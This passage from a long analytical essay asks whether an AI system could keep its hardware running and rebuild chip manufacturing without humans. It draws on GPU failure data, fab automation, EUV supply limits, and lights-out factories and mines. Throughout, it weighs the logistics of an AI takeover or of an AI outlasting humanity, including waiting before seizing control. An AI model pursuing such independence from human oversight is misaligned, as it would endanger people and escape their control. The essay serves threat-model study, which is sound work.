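| Natick, comparison servers on land | 2.9% | 97% | 87% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, seven-year life | 14% | 86% | 46% | 21% |
| AI Impacts, five-year life | 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| IBM, 2% a month | 22% | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| IBM, 5% a month | 46% | 54% | 5% | under 1% |

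The IBM rows overstate how many chips would die, because they count every hardware failure as permanent, though technicians or vendors repaired many of them. The Natick rows probably understate losses for GPUs, which run hotter. Actual losses in a well-kept stock of AI chips could fall anywhere in the wide range between the two.

AI Impacts may put the physical lifetime too low. Microsoft also planned to replace the Natick servers about every five years, although fewer than 1 per cent of them had failed after two. Owners replace old chips partly because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. An AI system that could not get new chips would not have this reason to discard working ones, and could keep them until they broke.

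### What the formula leaves out

A constant *f* ignores wear, which can make the estimate badly wrong, as the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee shows. Titan had 18,688 GPUs, and Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that there was about one failure a week in the early years. That is roughly 0.3 per cent a year, and at that rate the formula gives almost 99 per cent of the GPUs still working after five years. But failures began to rise in the second half of 2015, and at the peak Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, which would be 23 per cent over a full year.

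If the failure rate changes from year to year, the share of GPUs still working is the product of the shares that survive each year, (1 - *f*₁)(1 - *f*₂) and so on. Three years at Titan's early failure rate followed by two at its peak rate would leave about 58 per cent working. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that 4,220 of 19,319 older GPUs had failed, many at around three and a half years old.

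The cause was a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU, not in the GPU chip itself. Min and colleagues mention failing resistors, which are among the cheapest parts of a computer. Heat made the problem worse, and GPUs at the top of a rack failed sooner than those lower down. Staff could not easily repair the cards, so by July 2017 they had replaced 9,500 GPUs. Nvidia had stopped making that model, so somebody had to find or manufacture the replacements. Titan had other problems too, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) reports that the machine needed three rounds of rework on its GPU assemblies and circuit boards in nearly seven years.

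One defective product is not enough evidence to predict how current AI chips will age. But data centres buy tens of thousands of the same chip, so a hidden defect in a popular one could disable much of an AI system's hardware at about the same time. If the system had no replacements, it might be worth resoldering the cards one by one, which would require fine handwork and a supply of resistors.

The formula also omits failures of shared equipment. It assumes that chips fail one at a time, but a broken pump or a failed power unit can stop thousands of working chips together. The chips would normally shut themselves down before the heat destroyed them, then sit idle until something repaired the pump. Meta may have had only two interruptions from cooling because data centres have backup pumps and staff who repair one before the next fails, but without repairs each backup can be used only once.

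The loss also depends on whether anything can move parts between servers. Suppose that 87 per cent of GPUs survive for five years, as in the example above, and that a server is useful only if all eight of its GPUs work. The share of useful servers is then 0.87⁸, or about a third. Better software could use the GPUs that still work in a damaged server. Alternatively, a robot that could move working GPUs between damaged servers would bring nearly all the surviving GPUs back into use. A quite limited robot might therefore more than double the computing power left after five years without making any new parts.

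Spare chips would also help the AI system. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs than their jobs use, to cover failures. Lasting ten years without repairs would take a larger reserve. If 2.9 per cent of its chips failed each year, an AI system would need to start with about 1.3 times as many as it wanted at the end, and if 15 per cent failed, about five times as many. An AI system that held most of the world's data centres and no longer served human customers could easily have such a surplus. It could also run its chips slower and cooler, which would probably have reduced failures on Titan.

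### Robots in the data centre

Machines have long done some physical work in data centres. In large archives, for example, robotic arms fetch tape cartridges, each of which has the same shape and a known place. Replacing a GPU is less uniform, because designs change every year or two and the work involves latches, cables and hoses laid out for human hands.

Operators have commercial reasons to automate more of this work. When DatacenterDynamics asked whether robots might allow Microsoft to have human-free data centres, Walsh answered that the company was interested in robots mainly because "some of these new servers will be very heavy". A machine that lifts a server and slides it into a rack would do only part of a technician's job, but engineers could then redesign servers around the machine, with connectors that join when the server slides into place.

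Operators could also forgo repairs rather than automate them, as the Natick team did when it sealed its servers in and accepted that some would fail. William Chappell, a Microsoft vice president, said in 2020 that it was "a dream of ours" to make data centres reliable enough not to need human touch. Sealed sites would reduce an AI system's need for people even if nobody built a good repair robot.

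### The smallest base for rebuilding

All of this concerns how long an AI system could last on what it already had. A harder question is how little it could start with and still rebuild an industry. People have argued about this online, and their estimates of the minimum differ enormously.

One writer imagines that every human suddenly dies, leaving a single AI system with the ability of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels, and each set runs another copy of the AI system. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another. Solar panels work for about 30 years, and the writer thinks that well-treated GPUs could last for decades. The AI systems would therefore have a long time to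 learn how to make new chips, perhaps by simpler and slower methods than today's factories use.

This argument requires a highly skilled AI system but only fairly crude robots. The writer points out that students have built remotely controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, even without fingers. A person was steering, which suggests that poor control limits cheap robots more than poor hardware does. If the AI system could steer as well as a person and improvise like a very good engineer, crude machines might be enough. The AI system must also fit on one chip or a few, and today's most capable models need many more.

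Starting with only two robots would be risky, however good the AI system was. Suppose that each robot breaks down once a month on average and that the other needs two days to repair it. In each of the 24 breakdowns a year, the second robot would have about a one-in-fifteen chance of failing before it finished the repair. Both would therefore be out of action about 1.6 times a year, and if this happened even once, it could end the project. If repairs took two hours, it would happen about once in fifteen years. With a few dozen robots, the risk of all of them being out of action at once would be negligible, unless they all needed a part that nobody could make or find.

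Scavenging also takes more than collecting chips and panels. A 400-watt panel that averages a quarter of its maximum output supplies 100 watts, and a data-centre GPU can draw 700 watts, so each GPU would need about seven panels, plus batteries and suitable electronics. Data-centre GPUs plug into special boards, and a complete eight-GPU server can weigh over 100 kilograms. The first robots would do better to collect ordinary gaming computers, which are lighter and have their own power supplies and fans. These difficulties would slow the early stages but wouldn't make scavenging impossible.

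A critic of the scavenging argument replied that such robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. Asked what would break, he pointed to power stations and the collapse of the grid. But the imagined AI system does not use the grid, and once the critic understood this, he agreed that it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. His estimate of weeks or months is therefore reasonable for today's large data centres, which need outside power, but not for a chip with its own solar panel.

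The critic's remaining objections concern computing power and time. He expects the first AI systems capable of such a project to need far more computing power than one chip provides, which would tie them to large sites and make the loss of the grid serious. He had also suggested that rebuilding without modern industry could take at least 300 to 3,000 years, because the easily reached resources are gone and the AI systems would have very little computing power. Neither figure is based on a calculation. The shortage of resources is also doubtful in this scenario, since cities, scrapyards and warehouses would contain huge amounts of refined metal. The shortage of computing power is a better reason to expect a slow start, because a few slow-running AI systems would have to do the work of millions of specialists, even if each system were as capable as a brilliant engineer.

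Another writer sets the minimum much higher, at something like a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. He assumes an AI system of roughly human skill, which would rely on good robots rather than extraordinary improvisation. Existing robots are less capable. If he were uploaded into a computer after everyone else had died, with control of any 10,000 of them, he thought it would be hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs.

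One reply is that 10,000 robots would be unlikely to break irreparably all at once, and that whoever controlled them would inherit a planet full of GPUs, including millions still in their packaging, and so might not need a new one for decades. This reply is strong for chips but weaker for robots, because motors, gears and joints wear out with use, and most of the 10,000 would be vacuum cleaners or factory arms bolted to the floor. The quality of the robots matters more at this stage than the number of chips, and the larger base includes a factory so that robots can be replaced before they wear out.

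The two bases also require different amounts of preparation. An AI system that could rebuild from one chip and two robots would hardly need to prepare, because suitable equipment would be available in many places. A system that needed a robot factory and its own power plant would have to wait until somebody built them. The writer who proposed the larger base thought this would be quite hard within a year, because good robots were missing, but not very hard once AI was more integrated into the economy.

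## Making advanced chips

Spare chips could keep an AI system's data centres working for years, but a growing population of AI systems would need new chips much sooner. Advanced chips are probably the hardest product in the supply chain to make. They come from fabs, or chip factories, which rely on specialised suppliers in Asia, Europe and North America.

### From quartz to a finished accelerator

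An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 GPU starts as quartz, a form of silicon dioxide. Producers heat the quartz with carbon to remove the oxygen, turn the crude silicon into a gas, distil the gas and turn it back into solid silicon. Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think* describes the purified material as almost entirely free of defects. Wafer makers melt it in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from two companies' mines in North Carolina. They then dip a small seed crystal into the melt, slowly pull out one large crystal and saw it into discs 300 millimetres across.

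In the fab, machines cover each wafer with a thin film and a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. A lithography machine projects part of the circuit pattern onto the coating, a chemical developer washes away the exposed areas, and an etching machine removes the film underneath. Other machines implant atoms, clean the wafer and polish it flat. The fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, which takes thousands of steps.

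An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically. A packaging plant mounts the stacks beside the processor on a base with thousands of tiny connections. Test machines check the chips before and after packaging, because one bad part can ruin an expensive assembly.

| Step | Main firms | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pure quartz | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp (North Carolina) | Run and repair mining equipment, check purity |
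| Purified silicon | Wacker (Germany), Hemlock (Michigan), Tokuyama (Japan) | Collect and break up silicon rods, maintain the chemical plant |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany) | Set up furnaces, investigate flawed crystals |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Assemble, install, align and repair them |
| Etching and film machines | Lam Research and Applied Materials (California), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Clean chambers, replace worn parts, adjust settings |
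| Processor fabs | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | Maintain machines, trace the causes of defects |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States and Asia) | The same, and find faults in the stacks |
| Packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (mostly Asia) | Load materials, correct warping and misalignment |
| Test machines | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (Massachusetts) | Write tests, replace worn contacts, interpret failures |

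Losing one of these steps may not stop the others immediately, because firms keep stocks. When Hurricane Helene closed the North Carolina quartz mines for a couple of weeks in 2024, wafer makers kept producing. A longer loss would be much more serious at the steps with few suppliers. The Hoover Institution (2023) counted only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as able to make processors below 10 nanometres at commercial scale. (These figures are names for generations of technology and no longer measure a particular part of the chip.) Two other large manufacturers, UMC and GlobalFoundries, had chosen not to compete at that level. China's SMIC has since made 7-nanometre phone processors.

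### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography largely determines how small the parts of a chip can be. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly *k*λ/*NA*, where λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* is a factor good fabs can bring down to about 0.3. The best deep-ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an *NA* of 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and the usual *NA* of 0.33, can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

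An EUV machine produces this light by firing a powerful laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, briefly turning each one into a glowing plasma. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors, which the German firm Zeiss supplies. A finished machine weighs 180 tons, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States. The blog Counting Atoms puts the machine's price at about $350 million, more than that of a Boeing 787.

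ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Phenomenal World (2023) explains that the American government withdrew its funding and that Intel realised it could not pay for development alone. ASML was the only firm willing to make the long-term investment. It has a monopoly because the work was long and costly, and a rival would have to do much the same work. According to *The semiconductor supercycle*, the think tank CSIS reports that Chinese laboratories have reverse-engineered parts of an EUV machine. Copying parts is still a long way from building machines that a fab can rely on.

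In an EUV machine, tin gradually dirties the mirror nearest the plasma, and lasers, pumps and other parts wear out. ASML keeps engineers at or near its customers' fabs to maintain the machines, and the makers of etching machines also keep engineers there. In October 2022, new American export rules forced several equipment makers to withdraw staff from YMTC, a Chinese manufacturer of memory chips. YMTC's expansion suffered, but the company kept making chips and later introduced more advanced ones. A fab can evidently survive the sudden loss of many outside specialists, but YMTC still had its own experienced workforce and did not use EUV machines.

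### How much of a fab runs itself

Wafers move through a leading fab with almost no human handling. They travel in sealed boxes of 25 along rails under the ceiling, and software routes each box to its next machine. Sensors and inspection machines measure the results so that software can adjust the settings for later wafers. A Samsung engineer who develops AI models for chip production writes in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that fabs making chips for AI are already fully automated except for equipment maintenance and repair.

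Chip fabs still employ many people, because each fab contains hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. TSMC expected its first three fabs in Arizona to create about 6,000 jobs, or about 2,000 per fab. Korean press reports in late 2023 said that Samsung aimed to run its fabs without human labour by 2030. Even if Samsung no longer needs its own production staff, it may still call in engineers from ASML and other suppliers when machines fail.

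People also work out why chips fail. The yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is about *e*^(-*AD*), where *A* is the area of a chip in square centimetres and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. An H100 processor measures about 8.1 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 44 per cent of such chips would be flawless, and with 0.2 only about 20 per cent. For a chip of one square centimetre, the same increase in defects would reduce the yield only from 90 to 82 per cent. Manufacturers make many flawed large chips usable by switching off the damaged sections, but the yield of large AI processors still falls sharply when a fab loses control of its process.

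According to the Samsung engineer, the causes of defects are hard to find because steps affect one another in ways that nobody fully understands. A change at step 50 might cause a fault at step 350, and some faults appear only in large-scale production. Fabs therefore have to run real wafers, analyse the failures, change something and try again. A wafer can take months to process, and a leading fab typically needs one or two years to raise its yield. AI could greatly speed up the analysis, but the wafers would take just as long to process.

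Firms have a weaker incentive to automate the remaining repairs. The engineer estimates that perfectly reliable humanoid robots would raise a fab's output by less than 1 per cent. The robots would also need months of testing, because fitting the wrong one of two similar seals could cause enormous losses. Technicians are fairly quick to train, as introductory courses take 8 to 10 weeks and full qualifications take about two years. However, the essay cites a forecast that 39 per cent of American technician jobs could be vacant by 2030. Firms could reasonably stop automating when each fab still needed a few hundred people, and an AI system that intended to outlast humanity would be unable to run the fab without them.

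Cotra and Lee disagreed about this incentive in their debate. Lee thought that most routine work in fabs was already automated, and that firms mainly need people with very specific knowledge who will come in at night when a machine breaks. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more fabs, because demand for AI chips already strains TSMC's capacity. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable but suspected that the industry was short of expertise, and that robots would not necessarily relieve that shortage.

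Some online writers have argued that workers cannot be much of a bottleneck, since labour makes up only 20 to 30 per cent of a fab's costs. A critic replied with a standard economic formula in which output is *L*^α*K*^(1-α), where *L* is labour and *K* is machinery. If the market pays each according to what it adds, labour's share of costs is always α, however scarce workers are. With α at 0.25, ten times the machinery with the same workforce would give only 5.6 times the output. The formula may even understate how much a fab needs its workers, since it implies that a fab with 1 per cent of its staff would still produce about a third of its normal output. That seems far too high when machines need constant repairs.

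### Moving know-how to Arizona

Tacit knowledge is know-how that workers gain through practice and that nobody has written down. AI Impacts notes that chip-making organisations have found it difficult to copy one another's expertise. Intel developed a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new fab reproduces even the seemingly irrelevant details of an old one. The policy makes sense if engineers do not always know which details matter.

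TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, is the best recent test of how well this knowledge can be transferred. TSMC announced the plant in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying that it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment and would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. It also took about 600 American engineers to Taiwan for training. High-volume production of 4-nanometre chips began in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement.

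The plant then performed well. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said that its yield was about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, was more cautious in January 2025, calling the yields comparable to those in Taiwan. Both statements come from the company, but customers would soon have noticed poor yields.

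TSMC's Arizona plant is good evidence that chip-making skill can leave Taiwan. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen without the experts, because roughly half of the plant's 2,200 employees in mid-2024 had come from Taiwan. TSMC was also copying a process it had already perfected. Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC* distinguishes borrowing TSMC's expertise from building an American chip manufacturer from scratch, and Arizona is a case of borrowing. The early wafers also had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so production still depended on Taiwanese workers.

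If AI systems could run a fab at all, they could probably pass on the know-how much more easily than TSMC did. Each American engineer had to learn separately, but once one AI model had learned the work, its owner could copy it to every other fab in minutes. The copies would still have to adapt to local differences and would need robots for physical repairs.

### If every semiconductor worker vanished

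Lee illustrates how important tacit knowledge might be by imagining that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry suddenly disappears, while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remain. He thinks it quite possible that the survivors would need decades to restart the fabs. They would have to rediscover what thousands of people in Taiwan know about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault.

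Even experienced staff need time to restart a fab. The winter storm that disabled Texas power plants in February 2021 also cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, which took more than a month to return to normal. In Lee's case, people who had never seen the equipment would have to clean, repair and recalibrate it, perhaps after it had stood idle for a long time. They couldn't get help from the workers at ASML, Zeiss and the other suppliers, who would be gone too.

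Decades still seems rather long for a first working chip. If each round of full production tests takes three months, a normal yield improvement of one to two years allows four to eight consecutive rounds, while twenty years would allow 80. Lee's estimate is reasonable if the survivors needed at least ten times as many rounds as a normal team, or if they spent many years repairing equipment before they could begin. But they would have working designs, stored machine settings and records of past production. They could also test a few steps at a time and start with small, simple chips, which tolerate more defects. Decades is more believable for a return to good yields on the largest and most advanced chips, which would take much longer than making a first working chip.

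One of Cotra's two replies is that AI systems would already have the missing knowledge, because firms would have trained them on it through reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and receives a score for the results. She expects firms to try this because automating the Taiwanese workers' tasks would be profitable. The Samsung engineer's job, developing AI models for a fab, supports her view. But the training might remain incomplete for infrequent manual tasks, since firms would gain less from teaching a robot to replace a seal once every few months than from using AI to find patterns in production data.

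Her other reply is that AI systems might become so good at learning new things that missing knowledge would delay them only briefly. They could read the textbooks, do a task badly at first and improve by trial and error. This ability would matter most for rare faults, which would not appear often in any training data. A very capable AI system would choose experiments better than people do and waste fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be made. If it needed 20 rounds of experiments at three months each, they would take five years however fast it could think.

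Collier, the debate's moderator, asked about the many upstream suppliers, where firms have less reason to train AI on each specialised process. Cotra expected general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as language models learned many different mental tasks at once. This is more speculative than her expectations for fabs. If a pump supplier's workers know something that appears in no manual, and no company has trained an AI system to do their job, whether AI could replace them depends on how well it can improvise.

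An AI system that waited before trying to take over would also face an easier situation than the one in the thought experiment, because it could first learn from fab workers and run fabs alongside them.

### Whether chips would limit an automated economy

Binder (2026) calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double in size in about a year with present-day production methods. A commenter objected that advanced chips might be the main obstacle, because doubling their production every year would be hard with current technology. More spending, the commenter argued, would help only if it could quickly expand a very complex industry with long delays. The commenter thought chips might limit growth after several doublings, even if they did not limit the first.

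Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replied under the name djbinder that chips make up too small a share of the necessary equipment to limit growth. In the fastest-growing economy he modelled, all electronics account for 6.4 per cent of output, compared with 1.1 per cent in the United States today. He wrote that longer delays would only require a larger chip industry. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a broader sector.

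A product with a small share of total cost can still limit production if nothing can replace it. EUV machines may be such a product. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, puts ASML's output of these machines at about 70 a year, rising to about 100 by 2030, when about 700 would exist. At that rate the stock would grow by about 14 per cent a year. To double it in one year, ASML would have to produce 700 machines, seven times its planned output, and Zeiss and the other suppliers would have to expand too.

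The Samsung engineer expects only modest acceleration in the near term. The essay starts from a forecast that capacity for advanced chips will grow by 14 per cent a year, doubling every 5.3 years. In the essay's scenario, AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, and capable humanoid robots are available. The engineer thinks growth would then rise to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent a year over the next two or three years, doubling capacity every 4.1 to 4.5 years. Assembling an EUV machine takes four or five months, or seven to nine with installation, and building a leading fab takes two to four years.

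The engineer calls the forecast a guess and wrote the essay with heavy use of an AI model. The essay is also careless in places, giving ASML's output as 65 EUV machines a year in one passage and 65 a quarter in another. The annual figure is close to the one in the interview notes. The forecast covers only two or three years and mostly takes the number of suppliers and factories as given. Binder asks what would happen after the economy had been rebuilt for growth, so Binder and the engineer could both be right.

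More spending could ease some of these limits. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, point out that fabs cost surprisingly little compared with what customers pay for AI hardware. They estimate that TSMC spent $150 billion on equipment and buildings over five years. If that investment loses its value over five years and Nvidia uses a fifth of TSMC's capacity, Nvidia's share is $6 billion a year. Nvidia was using that capacity to generate about $200 billion of revenue. Customers could therefore afford to pay chip makers and their suppliers far more to expand, although ASML's suppliers would still need time to train people and build precision equipment.

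An AI system could also take over capacity that now serves other customers. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* notes that AI chips use only a small part of the world's chip-making capacity. If AI chips used a fifth of TSMC's suitable capacity, converting the rest would multiply their production by five, a little more than two doublings, without any new fabs. The most advanced lines have less capacity left to convert. According to the interview notes, Nvidia has already secured over 70 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027.

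The chip industry's history gives the sceptics some support. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* notes that the industry has outgrown the world economy for decades, and has used better chips to design better chips, without growth becoming explosive. But people built and ran the fabs throughout that time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a cycle in which robots mine the materials, build the fabs and operate them, and the new chips then help to design better robots. Nobody has ever had such robots, so past growth is weak evidence of how fast that cycle would be.

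### Falling back on older chips

Another commenter on Binder's post pointed out that EUV might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to expand. Fabs can make 7-nanometre chips with deep-ultraviolet machines by exposing a layer several times with shifted patterns. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, without EUV. ASML sells several hundred deep-ultraviolet machines a year, and Nikon makes them too.

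Falling back on older chips would take more chips and more power for the same amount of computing. At its rated peak, an H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second and draws 700 watts. An A100 performs 312 trillion and draws 400 watts. Replacing one H100 therefore takes about 3.2 A100s (989/312), which together draw about 1,270 watts, 1.8 times as much power. The table makes the same comparison for two older chips and adds one by memory speed, which often limits how fast a finished AI model runs. Google's first TPU performs only simpler 8-bit calculations, so the table compares it with the H100's 8-bit speed.

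| Older chip | Process | Number to match one H100's calculations | Power | Number to match its memory speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 3.2 | 1.3 kW | 1.6 | 0.7 kW |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 7.9 | 2.4 kW | 3.7 | 1.1 kW |
| Google TPU (2015) | 28 nm | 22 | 1.6 kW | 99 | 7.4 kW |

These are peak ratings, and a real system would lose more performance by spreading its work over many chips. Matching Nvidia's B200, which is newer than the H100, would also take about seven A100s and nearly three times the power. Even so, the penalty for giving up EUV is much smaller than the gap between the newest and oldest machines might suggest. With A100s, the 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier solar example would need about 180 megawatts, and therefore 720 megawatts of solar panels instead of 400.

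Fabs would also have to process more wafers. The H100, A100 and V100 are almost the same size, so 3.2 times as many chips would require about 3.2 times as much silicon at the same yield. The A100 and V100 also use high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which would remain bottlenecks. The TPU avoids both by using ordinary memory, which is why it takes so many TPUs to match one H100's memory speed. A new design on the same 28-nanometre process could probably do better than the 2015 TPU.

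Whether an economy could tolerate these penalties depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central assumption is 0.23 quadrillion calculations a second per worker. A server with eight A100s performs about 2.5 quadrillion and draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, so it could replace about 11 workers. Older chips would then hardly slow the economy. At the top of the range he cites, the requirement is 100 times higher, and replacing one worker would take about nine such servers and 60 kilowatts. In that case efficient chips would be close to essential, and a shortage of EUV machines could hold back growth for years.

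Falling back on older chips would also make it easier to find or replace the skills needed. Many more firms can make 28-nanometre chips than 3-nanometre ones, the older processes tolerate more error, and used equipment is widely available. But old fabs break down too, and many have less automated wafer transport than new ones. An AI system that relied on them would need fewer rare specialists but possibly more robots.

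## Mines and factories that run with few workers

Machines already do most of the physical work in some plants other than chip fabs. Some factories run for a night or a weekend with nobody inside, which engineers call lights-out operation because robots can work in the dark. Some mines use driverless trucks. These sites come closer than most to running without people, but they still employ some, and the remaining jobs suggest which tasks tend not to be automated.

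### Five million industrial robots

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, up 11 per cent, and 59 per cent of them went to China. Since the total number in use grew by about 410,000, roughly 190,000 robots must have gone out of service.

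At 9 per cent a year, the stock would double in about eight years. The federation, which represents the robot industry, expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. This growth is far slower than the yearly doubling that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. His calculation assumes AI systems that can do all human work, so the slower growth isn't evidence against it.

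The federation counts programmable arms that move along at least three axes, so the 5 million do not include driverless trucks or ordinary machine tools. Most of these arms repeat a few movements in one place. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066 per 10,000, but even there employees outnumber robots by about nine to one. Korean factories have installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019, with no clear upward trend.

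### Robots that build robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and factory controls, probably has the most famous lights-out factories. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) cites an estimate that FANUC's robots build 50 robots a day and can run untended for up to 30 days. Journalists were already reporting both numbers in 2003, so the estimate is a poor guide to FANUC's present factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics, FANUC was producing about 8,000 robots a month, or more than 260 a day, by the time it made its 750,000th.

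FANUC itself makes weaker claims about running without people. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that opened in September 2018 and makes metal parts for robots. Its 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots, run unattended for long hours. Robot arms pick raw pieces out of a jumbled pile with a magnet or a suction hand, and driverless carts carry them between stages. Cameras find each piece so that a robot can load it. If a camera fails to find one, the system tries again instead of stopping, which avoids many small interruptions that would need a worker. A conveyor takes the finished parts to a robot factory next door.

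Visual inspection and the inspection of screws remain hard to automate at FANUC's Tsukuba factory, where the company also monitors the temperature to protect workers from heatstroke. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, its machining plants can run unattended at night and on weekends, but in other plants workers assemble heavy parts and machine-tool spindles alongside robots. All of these details come from FANUC, which does not give the number of workers in either account. The share of work done by people seems to be shrinking. When FANUC moved some of its machining into a new factory in June 2024, it also automated some of the set-up work, such as changing the jaws that grip metal in a lathe.

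Factories that run unattended usually depend on workers to prepare the machines beforehand. Fabco-Air, a manufacturer of pneumatic parts in Florida, had used lights-out methods for 18 years when its operations director described them to Machine Design. Workers set up and test the machine tools during the day, and the machines then run through the night and weekend. Magazines feed them metal bars, robots collect the finished parts, and cameras measure the parts so that the controls can correct for a worn tool or shut off a machine with a broken one. When something else goes wrong, an operator at home checks a phone app and decides whether to drive in.

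Robots at a newer factory in Japan need less exact programming because they can plan their movements from broad instructions. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that Yaskawa Electric's plant entered full operation in July 2026, with AI-equipped robots assembling other robots of the same kind. The robots try again after a failure, which has raised their reported success rate at fastening screws from 99 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

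If a product has 200 screws, raising a robot's success rate per screw from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the chance that it fastens all of them correctly from 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰) to 82 per cent. But even at the higher rate, a line that fastens 100,000 screws a day would have about 100 daily failures, which a person or another machine would have to deal with.

### Xiaomi's phone factory

In July 2024 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi launched a phone factory in Beijing's Changping district. New Atlas reported that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had announced 11 production lines on which "100% of the key processes are automated". BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* made the stronger claim that the factory runs with no workers on site.

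That claim is wrong. Notebookcheck, which visited the plant, reports that a line making 600 phones an hour has 220 employees. A conventional line needed about 450 employees to make 300 phones an hour. Notebookcheck lists Xiaomi among its sources, so the staffing figures may come from the company. If they are right and both counts cover the same shifts, labour per phone has fallen by roughly three quarters, from 1.5 hours to about 22 minutes.

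The remaining workers at Xiaomi's phone factory do both fairly simple and skilled jobs. They load components into the machines that mount them on circuit boards, and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment, according to VnExpress' *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* also lists supervision and maintenance among their jobs. It gives the factory's output as about one phone every 3.15 seconds, or 10 million a year, rather than the one per second that is popularly claimed.

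Xiaomi told Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, that the factory is 81 per cent automated and that 99 per cent of its phones pass. The 81 per cent is hard to interpret because it could be a share of the steps, the machines or the working time. If 1 per cent of the phones fail, the factory makes about 100,000 faulty phones a year, which somebody has to repair or scrap.

### Driverless trucks in an iron ore mine

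Rio Tinto has used driverless haul trucks in the Pilbara, a remote iron ore region of Western Australia, since 2008. A central system assigns each truck a route, satellite positioning keeps it on the road, and sensors stop it if something is in the way. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise the fleet. Rio Tinto estimated that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, or nearly two hours more a day. Much of that probably came from not stopping for breaks and shift changes.

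Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine, which opened in 2022, had driverless trucks, drills and water carts from the start. It can produce 43 million tonnes of ore a year, and the company expected it to need about 600 permanent workers, which works out at about 72,000 tonnes per worker a year. The output and worker figures come from the company, and the worker count probably leaves out contractors who come for major repairs.

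Driverless trucks removed one of the largest groups of workers at these mines but left dozens of smaller jobs, and most of the remaining work is less regular than driving a fixed route. People usually still operate the excavators that load the trucks, and crews load the drilled holes with explosives. Others clear fallen rocks, refuel vehicles, change tyres taller than a person, and repair crushers and conveyors.

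### Why firms leave the last few per cent to people

Lee expects most industries to adopt arrangements like these. In his debate with Cotra, he predicted that firms would automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the whole system. He thinks most of the machines will be specialised, because specialised machines are cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a robot with human abilities. A robot bolted to the floor might do 90 per cent of a task if somebody sets a box of parts beside it, and paying that person costs less than building a robot that can fetch the box.

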